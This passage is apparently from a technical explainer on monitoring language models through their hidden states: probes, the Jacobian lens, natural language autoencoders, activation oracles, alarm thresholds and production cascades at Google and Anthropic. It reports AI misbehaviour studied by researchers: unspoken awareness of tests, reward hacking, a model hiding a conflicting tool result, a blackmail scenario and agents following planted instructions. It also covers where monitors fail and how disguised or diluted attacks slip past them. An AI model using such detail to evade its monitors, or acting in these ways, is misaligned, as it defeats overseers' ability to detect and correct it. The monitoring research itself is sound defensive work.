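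A monitor may also be able to read a single neuron instead of using a probe. In the small Llama 2, the feed-forward network in each layer computes 11,008 intermediate numbers, called neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, they found individual neurons that were highly relevant to particular features of the text. Once someone has found the right neuron, they only need to set the threshold. The hook has to be inside the feed-forward network because these numbers never appear separately in the residual stream.

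With 352,256 neurons to choose from, some will score well by chance alone. Suppose the firm ranks them on 50 invented and 50 real citations, and none of them contains any information about whether a citation is invented. If the neurons were independent, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.77. With 1,000 citations of each kind, it would be about 0.56. The firm therefore needs to test the neuron it chooses on fresh examples, as it does when choosing a layer.

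The costs in the table are for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. A 7-billion-parameter model itself performs roughly 7 billion multiplications per token.

| Detector | What it needs | Multiplications per reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 4,096 | Misses targets that depend on combinations |
| Difference of means | Labelled examples, no training | 4,096 | Gives noisy numbers too much weight |
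| Cosine to two centres | Labelled examples, no training | About 12,000 | Discards length |
| Network with 64 units | More labelled examples | About 262,000 | Harder to inspect |
| Probe on 65,536 sparse features | A trained autoencoder and labelled examples | About 268 million | The right feature may be missing |
| Single neuron | Labelled examples to find it | None | Many targets have no neuron of their own |

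All of these detectors read one hidden state at a time, so a live service also has to combine the readings from many tokens, for example with the attention probes mentioned earlier.

### The Jacobian lens

A detector can only find what someone trained or selected it to find. An investigator who doesn't yet know what is wrong needs a tool for generating hypotheses. The simplest such tools translate a hidden state into words from the model's vocabulary.

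The oldest of these, the logit lens, takes the matrix $W_U$ that converts a model's final hidden state into token scores and applies it to a hidden state from a middle layer. This works well near the end of the network, but earlier layers may represent the same concept in a different direction.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in their 2026 Anthropic study, corrects for this change. Suppose someone increases one number in the hidden state at layer 16 by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table that records how much each final number moves for each starting number. The researchers averaged these tables over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

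$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

The average is meant to keep what a hidden state generally disposes the model to write, now or later, and to remove what is peculiar to one prompt. To read a new hidden state, the software multiplies it by the matrix and then carries out the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

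For example, suppose hidden states have two numbers, and the final layer uses the first for "ant" and the second for "spider". The hidden state at a middle layer is (2, 1). The logit lens reads it as "ant". If the later layers swap the two numbers on average, $J_\ell$ swaps them too, giving (1, 2), and the Jacobian lens reads "spider". (The example leaves out the normalization step.)

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the Jacobian lens finds steps that the model takes but does not write. They collected six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step. For example, completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8 involves the intermediate step "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered more of these steps than the logit lens on all six sets, though only by a modest margin on two. It also beat the tuned lens, which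 trains a map at each layer to predict the model's final output and so tends to skip the intermediate steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

To test whether the model uses what the lens displays, the researchers edited the hidden states. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swaps work only because the "ant" direction contains some "6".

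Most of a difference-of-means direction may have little to do with the model's answer, even if the direction is useful for detection. In the same study, the researchers computed such directions for 90 two-step questions by averaging the hidden states of prompts that implied the same unspoken concept and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They split each direction into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder.

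Each lens direction belongs to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the lens doesn't show how the words it lists are related. Readings from about the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The model also uses some information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed line lengths, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that the lens would catch every plan, and suggest that a well-practised bad habit might escape it.

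*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an outside test, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on all 11 layers tested in the small GPT-2 and on 22 of 23 in the medium one. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues had worked mainly with large production models and left open whether small ones behave the same way. The ranking also depends on the test. In their own comparison, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token but the best at recovering hidden steps. A firm that uses a small open model should still check the lens on that model before relying on it.

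Two later versions try to reduce the noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the software traces effects back through the layers, which gives clearer readings from early ones. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, includes this change and also sorts the hidden states at each layer into clusters. It computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights:

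$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_c \alpha_c J_{\ell,c}$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that produce poor readings. The sum is still a single matrix, so the new lens can replace the old one without extra computation in use. In Anthropic's tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either of the others, although the company calls these results preliminary.

The Jacobian lens takes little compute to run once someone has calculated its matrix. A full reading scores every token in the vocabulary, but an operator interested in only a few words can calculate their directions in advance. Checking for "fake" then takes the same compute as a linear probe, apart from the normalization, and needs no labelled examples. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* finds that monitoring with a small dictionary adds almost no compute to text generation.

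### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words can't express a thought such as "the user is probably not a native English speaker". The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead describe a hidden state in whole paragraphs, using two copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with the hidden state in place of one token's vector and writes a description of about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, rebuilds the hidden state from the description alone.

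Training takes place in two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes short summaries of what a model would need to keep track of at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the hidden states, and the reconstructor learns to go the other way.
2. The verbalizer writes new descriptions, and the reconstructor turns them back into vectors. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for a small rebuilding error, while the reconstructor learns from the same examples. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text.

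The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average vector and 1 if it rebuilds every vector perfectly. The first stage reached 0.3 to 0.4 and the second 0.6 to 0.8. When they left out the first stage in early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

A good reconstruction could depend on a private code between the two models. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

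Editing a description can also change what the model writes. While Claude Opus 4.6 was composing a couplet about a carrot, the description of its hidden state at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, converted the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. About half the time, the model then used "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme. Some of the other outputs were odd, so the description captured only part of the plan.

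In the most practical check, the descriptions helped researchers find a fault in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written entirely in English. Russian came up repeatedly in the descriptions long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the one obvious cue in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

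### Checking for unspoken awareness of a test

The claim that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized tests without mentioning them is harder to verify because nobody can observe what the model believed. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the descriptions changed too. For each transcript, they described the hidden states at 50 random tokens in the model's replies. A grading model then marked the transcript as "aware" if at least one description indicated that the model thought it was being tested. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

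In real use, the method flagged two of 50 transcripts of people at Anthropic using the company's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text.

In the second check, the researchers steered the model's hidden states towards or away from awareness of being tested. The share of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations, but the verbalizer may simply have detected the vector they had added, which makes this evidence weaker. The third check avoids that problem. The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone in a laboratory. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, although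 several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Together, the first and third checks are reasonable evidence that the descriptions detect something related to the belief, but they don't measure how strong or common the belief is. Small error rates also add up, because a transcript is flagged if any of its 50 descriptions is positive. If one description in 1,000 were wrongly positive, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. The method can miss cases too. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model mentioned its suspicion in the text more often than the descriptions did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens were a small part of a reply several thousand tokens long.

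### Why a fluent description can be false

For text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle whose name never appeared in the text. Such errors were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat as training went on.

The training method helps to explain these errors. The reward depends on how close the rebuilt vector is to the original, and naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty may bring it closer than naming no chronicle. The verbalizer is also a language model and tends to fill in plausible details. It can draw conclusions that go beyond the hidden state, which a weighted sum can hardly do. Even a completely accurate description would be incomplete, since the descriptions leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

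Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some signs that a claim in a description is true. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. All these tests concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model is thinking may be either more reliable or less.

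The researchers therefore use descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. In one case, they rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's features showed that it had computed the answer in advance and given it more weight than the tool's result.

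The descriptions also helped agents investigating the Haiku model with the chocolate recipes to identify the underlying cause without access to the training data. The choice of layer was critical, though. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual quirks.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a specific question about a hidden state, such as "Is the model aware that it is being evaluated?" Like the verbalizer, it is a language model that receives hidden states as input. Its training data pair hidden states with questions and known answers.

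Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied whether an oracle's confidence is any guide to its accuracy. In their setup, the model under study first processes a prompt, and the software records its hidden states $h_k$ at the last ten tokens. The oracle's own prompt contains ten placeholder tokens followed by the question. At an early layer, the software adds the direction of each recorded hidden state to the oracle's hidden state $r_k$, scaled to the same length:

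$$\tilde{r}_k = r_k + \lVert r_k \rVert \frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k \rVert}$$

For example, if $r_k = (3, 4)$ and $h_k = (0, 10)$, the result is $(3, 4) + 5 \times (0, 1) = (3, 9)$. The edit affects only the oracle, not the model under study.

For the test, each studied model had learned one of 20 secret words, which it would hint at but never write. The oracle had to name the word. Each oracle was tested on 6,000 cases, which combined the 20 words with 100 prompts for the studied model and three phrasings of the question. Four oracles, built on models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, answered between 17% and 65% correctly in free text. Guessing from the list of words would give 5%. Accuracy again depended heavily on the layer. One oracle got 41% right with hidden states from three-quarters of the way through the network and 6% with those from the middle.

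The researchers compared five ways of estimating confidence:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Ask the oracle for its confidence from 0 to 100 | No useful signal |
| Fixed labels | Score five options from "very low" to "very high" by their probabilities | Some useful signal |
| Answer probability | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Well calibrated after rescaling on labelled cases |
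| Repeated sampling | Ask 20 times and take the share of the commonest answer | Best calibrated for free text |
| Forced choice | Score each of the 20 candidate words directly | Most accurate, and best at separating right from wrong answers |

In one example, the secret word was "blue", and an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Repeated sampling gave confidence estimates of 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. The oracle's stated confidence was also higher on average when its answer was wrong. Five labelled secret words were enough to tune the sampling method, but it takes 20 generations per question.

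Forced choice more than doubled the accuracy of one oracle. Torrielli and colleagues think this is because a free-text answer can lose probability to generic words such as "secret". But forced choice always picks an answer from the list it is given, even if the right one is missing, and an investigator looking for a model's hidden goal will seldom have a complete list. The secret-word task may also be unusually clear-cut. The researchers cite earlier tests on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

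A question can lead an oracle to make up an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it produced a confident explanation about memorable brand names. An autoencoder's description can be just as wrong, but it isn't a response to a question, so a theme that appears there is somewhat stronger evidence than one in an oracle's answer.

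These tools are also too slow to screen everything a service writes. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing one layer's hidden states for every token of a 1,000-token memo would mean generating about half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of computation. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

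For the law firm, a linear probe is the obvious tool for scoring every citation, perhaps with a few Jacobian-lens words beside each score. If the probe kept flagging genuine cases from one county court, the engineers could describe the hidden states at a few dozen of those citations and look for a common theme. They would still need to test any explanation on new examples, because a description of *Harlow v. Brandt* as "a fabricated case" could itself be wrong.

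## From token readings to an alarm in a live service

If the law firm's probe reads every token of a 2,000-token memo, it produces about 2,000 scores. To decide whether to send the memo or hold it back, the firm needs a rule for combining those scores and a threshold for the result.

### Combining the scores

Let $s_t$ be the score at token $t$ before the sigmoid, so any score above 0 looks suspicious. In one memo, a single token scores +4 and the other 1,999 score −2. The mean is −1.997, almost the same as the −2 it would be without the suspicious token, while the maximum is 4. The name *Harlow v. Brandt* takes up several tokens, so the table also shows a memo in which five consecutive tokens score +4.

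| Rule | Formula | One token at +4 | Five in a row at +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Maximum of a rolling mean, $w = 10$ | $\max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} s_{t-k}$ | −1.4 | 1.0 |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)m_{t-1}$, then $\max_t m_t$ | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Softmax weighting, $\phi = 1$ | $\sum_t s_t \exp(s_t/\phi) \,/\, \sum_t \exp(s_t/\phi)$ | −1.0 | 1.0 |

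(The moving average is assumed to have settled at −2 before the suspicious tokens arrive.)

With a threshold of 0, the mean misses both memos. The mean is reasonable when the evidence is spread over the whole text. To detect models that exploit flaws in the tests they are given, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) averages over the tokens of a reply, then over layers, and raises an alarm at 0.5. An invented citation is a small part of a memo, so the firm should not use the mean.

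The maximum catches both memos, but it also lets a single false reading set off the alarm. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, about 18% of harmless 2,000-token memos would set off the alarm.

With a rolling mean, the single token doesn't trigger the alarm, but the run of five does. An exponential moving average gives the same result if $\alpha$ is small. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the two memos score −1.4 and 0.5. The exponential average also needs less memory, because the software stores one number between tokens instead of the last ten. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this average in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* to keep long prompts from diluting the score of a short dangerous passage. They converted each score to a number between 0 and 1 before averaging.

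Softmax weighting gives higher scores more weight, and the temperature $\phi$ controls how much more. The weighted average approaches the maximum score when $\phi$ is very low and the mean when it is very high.

In all these rules, a token's weight depends on its position or its own score. An attention probe instead learns two directions, $q$ for how much a token should count and $v$ for what it indicates:

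$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t \exp(q \cdot h_t)\,(v \cdot h_t)}{\sum_t \exp(q \cdot h_t)}$$

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two directions can pick out different tokens. In one prompt, the word "jammer" had a high value, but "research" and "purposes" had more weight, so the probe rated the prompt as low-stakes. The software can keep running totals of the numerator and denominator, so it doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens when a new one arrives.

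Softmax weighting and attention both divide a fixed amount of weight among all the tokens, so each token's share shrinks as the input gets longer. In a text of 200,000 tokens, the five suspicious ones would get only 1% of the softmax weight, and the combined score would fall from 1.0 to −1.9.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe two designs that avoid this. Both first pass each hidden state through a small neural network to get a shorter vector $y_t$. MultiMax has several value directions, called heads, and adds up the highest score for each:

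$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_t \,(v_h \cdot y_t)$$

Harmless text can't dilute these maxima, however long it is, but a longer text gives each head more chances of a false reading. The other design, the max of rolling means attention probe, computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \exp(q \cdot y_j)\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \exp(q \cdot y_j)}$$

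The formula is for one head, and the researchers used ten by default.

A recurrent probe carries a small memory from token to token. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, use one called a minGRU, with a memory of 128 numbers. It works like an exponential moving average in which the network calculates a separate $\alpha$ for each number at each token:

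$$m_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,m_{t-1} + \alpha_t\,\tilde{m}_t$$

Here $\tilde{m}_t$ is the new content the network computes from the current token. The probe can therefore learn to keep an early warning through thousands of harmless tokens, or to drop it when the model refuses.

### Choosing the threshold

To set a threshold for the citation probe, the firm could take 1,000 memos in which a clerk has confirmed every citation and record the highest citation score in each. If it sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest of these scores, ten memos score above it, a false positive rate of 1%. If 90 of 100 memos known to contain invented citations also score above the threshold, the detection rate is 90%.

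If the firm had set the threshold so that 1% of genuine citations scored above it, and the errors were independent, a memo with six genuine citations would have a 5.9% chance of a false alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) gives an example in which a 5% false alarm rate per reading becomes a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent readings. The threshold should therefore be based on the false alarm rate for whatever the alarm interrupts, whether that is a memo, a conversation or a day's work by an agent.

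The 1% is also only an estimate. With ten of 1,000 memos above the threshold, the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%. Gao gives a rule for choosing a threshold that keeps the rate below a limit with a stated confidence. For 95% confidence in a 1% limit, the firm would have to set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which leaves four memos above it. With fewer harmless examples, there may be no suitable threshold. Even if the threshold is the highest harmless score, the number of independent examples needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the limit, as in the test for unchanged outputs. The firm would need 59 examples for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

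A monitor with a good AUROC still needs this exercise. Gao tested monitors on an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the agent had read a tool result containing planted instructions, each monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them, with ten attempts at each case. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. Gao had planned to require at least 40 such cases and therefore treats the test as too small to settle how well the monitors work. The results still suggest that thresholds may not carry over from one set of tasks to another.

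### When bad replies are rare

Suppose the assistant's provider produces a million replies, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, help someone forge a court document. A sensor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 900 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless replies, or 9,990. Only about one alarm in twelve is correct, so refusing every flagged request would mostly turn away honest users.

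A cascade sends the flagged replies to a slower and more accurate detector, usually a language model that reads the text. If that detector keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, 855 true alarms and about 200 false ones remain. Four in five alarms are then true, and the share of bad replies caught falls only from 90% to 85.5%.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make errors independently, so the harmless replies flagged by the sensor are no harder for the language model to judge than other harmless replies. They may well be harder, because the sensor flags the ones that look most like forgery. If the language model kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%, about 2,000 false alarms would remain, and only 30% of the remaining alarms would be genuine.

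The cost of a cascade is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs per reply of the two stages and $f$ is the share of replies that the sensor passes on. In the example, $f$ is 1.1%. If it took as much computation to check a reply as to write it, checking everything would double the provider's bill, but the cascade would add about 1% to it.

Cunningham and colleagues tested such cascades on models from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to get information about building biological weapons. As a single detector, a probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which cost about 0.6% as much to run as the main model. Taking the maximum of the exponential moving average instead put the probe between classifiers that cost 2% and 9%. As the screen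 for a classifier as large as the main model, this probe cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. (Anthropic gives illustrative costs for its probes because the real ones would reveal the model's design.)

At some settings, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone. The researchers think the two stages made different mistakes, so the probe removed many prompts that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged. But they did not test the cascade against people trying to evade it. A prompt that gets past the probe never reaches the large classifier, so the cascade is no harder to evade than the probe.

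### Screening for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with language-model monitors for detecting high-stakes conversations, a broad category in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Examples include medical and investment advice. Because a conversation can be high-stakes without anyone doing anything wrong, this kind of detector is more useful for deciding what to check than what to block.

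The researchers trained the probes entirely on synthetic data. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on a few telltale words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages rated 4 to 7 and those where its confidence was below 8. They also removed messages that a simple word-count classifier could label from a few words such as "minor" or "trivial".

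The probes read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The six test sets included medical records, mental health posts and conversations with tool-using assistants, all quite unlike the training data. GPT-4o labelled these too, and half of each set was high-stakes. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. Probes that combined token readings by attention, softmax weighting or the mean did best, and those that read only the last token did badly.

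The mean probably did well because the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation and the texts were short, at most about 4,000 tokens. This result is consistent with the mean's failure on long prompts.

The probes' AUROC was comparable to that of monitors made from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, though larger prompted models did better. The gap was clearer at a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm affects the user.

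The probes' main advantage is that they need little computation. An attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. The probe's figure excludes the work of computing the hidden states, because the service has already done that to write its reply.

Adding 32 real labelled examples from the test setting noticeably improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor. The researchers did not give the same extra examples to the fine-tuned language models, which might also have improved.

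The study's cascade sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a second detector, then averaged the two detectors' scores for those cases. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the second detector, checking 40% of cases was as accurate as running the Llama model on every case. Selecting cases near the median suits a test set that is half high-stakes, because the median falls near the boundary between the classes. In a service where one reply in 1,000 is bad, the median reply is ordinary, so the operator should send the highest-scoring replies to the second detector instead.

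Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but changed its rating when the researchers removed "emergency". The probe was also trained and tested on GPT-4o's labels, so it may have learned to predict those labels rather than the actual stakes, though human annotators largely agreed with the labels on the samples they checked. In Gao's later test on this benchmark, a monitor that combined hidden states with features of the text had an AUROC of 0.957, but caught only 64% of high-stakes cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

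### Prompts of a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Legitimate security work makes this hard, since a request to find a weakness in some code may come from the code's owner. Gemini also accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, which can contain whole codebases and a single harmful request.

They trained most of their probes on 3,175 prompts, none of them long, and tested them on long ones. They made the long prompts by combining short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data.

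The threshold minimized a weighted error rate in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. The developers could tolerate some false alarms on harmless security questions, so these counted less than missed attacks.

| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attack prompts missed | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
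| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Max of rolling means attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The mean and ordinary attention missed nearly all the long attacks, as expected from the dilution arithmetic. The moving average and MultiMax caught them but flagged too many harmless prompts. Among the designs in the table trained only on short prompts, only the max of rolling means attention probe kept both missed attacks and false alarms low, and the researchers selected it for further tests.

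Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but took 22 times the computing resources, because the hidden states of so many tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its test score. After trying about 2,500 designs, it produced a probe with a weighted error of 2.53%, which was not reliably different from the selected probe's.

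Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error in the paper's results, although the paper states at one point that a probe outperformed all the language models. The case for the probe is that its error is nearly as low at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The cascade uses two thresholds on the probe score. It classifies prompts below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and sends only the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report beating Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts were equally long, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the two figures presumably describe different settings. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in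 accuracy.

Google drew on these findings when it deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini. The published figures come from test sets, not live traffic, and they cover only prompts, so they don't show whether a probe could stop a harmful reply partway through. The selected probe missed 42% of attack requests that another model had disguised, while Flash missed 21%.

### Anthropic's production cascade

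Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are detectors trained on conversations that language models write according to a list of permitted and forbidden content. They mainly guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original version increased computation by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced most of that added computation with a linear probe.

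The training data had one label for each exchange between a user and the model, but the probe has to score every token. Two replies might begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns harmful. If every token gets the label of its exchange, training pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%.

The researchers changed the training in two ways. They averaged the raw scores $z_t$ over the last 16 tokens, so one stray token could not dominate, and they weighted the loss towards the places where the probe was most confident of harm:

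$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\bar{z}_j/\tau)}$$

$$L = -\sum_t w_t \big[\,y \ln \sigma(\bar{z}_t) + (1-y)\ln(1-\sigma(\bar{z}_t))\,\big]$$

With the temperature set to $\tau = 1$, a position with an average score of +3 gets about 400 times the weight of one at −3. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening of a reply a low score with almost no penalty, even if the reply later turns harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes any confident false alarm, which suits a service where one alarm ends the reply. In use, the software replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average.

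In offline tests on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, each change helped, and the two together worked best. Reading every layer was better than reading a few. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

The researchers tested four complete systems, which differed in design and in the model they guarded. The compute column shows the compute used by the safeguards alone, scaled so that the top row is 100.

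| System | Guarded model | Compute | Serious failures found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
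| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the cascade of two language models, the small classifier used about a third as much compute per input as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. It accounted for about 77% of the total compute because it had to process every input. Using a probe for this first stage eliminates almost all of that compute.

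In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those, the decision depends on both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The system ran as a shadow deployment for a month starting in December 2025, recording which exchanges it would have refused. Of every million exchanges, it would have sent about 55,000 to the classifier and refused 500.

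Anthropic's savings figures come from different comparisons. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade of two language models. A hundredfold saving comes from a separate offline test that compared a cascade with running the Haiku-based classifier on everything. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the total cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. It also reports that refusals fell 87% from the original rate of 0.38%. They fell by about a third compared with the top row of the table and rose slightly compared with the other two systems.

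The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on cost. A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. At the rate in the table's top row, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce between three and four such failures. If attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none even without any real improvement. But the attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions.

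The offline tests also examined whether the stages make independent errors. When ranking attack attempts, the probe agreed with the Haiku-based classifier less than a smaller external classifier did. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku-based classifier's score also worked better than averaging the two external classifiers' scores. The errors of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier overlap less than those of two language models trained for the same job, though they are not fully independent.

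False alarms on ordinary biology remained a problem. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, a group that includes some of the same Anthropic researchers, blame the weighted loss for letting a few technical terms decide the outcome. They instead average the eight highest 16-token windows during training:

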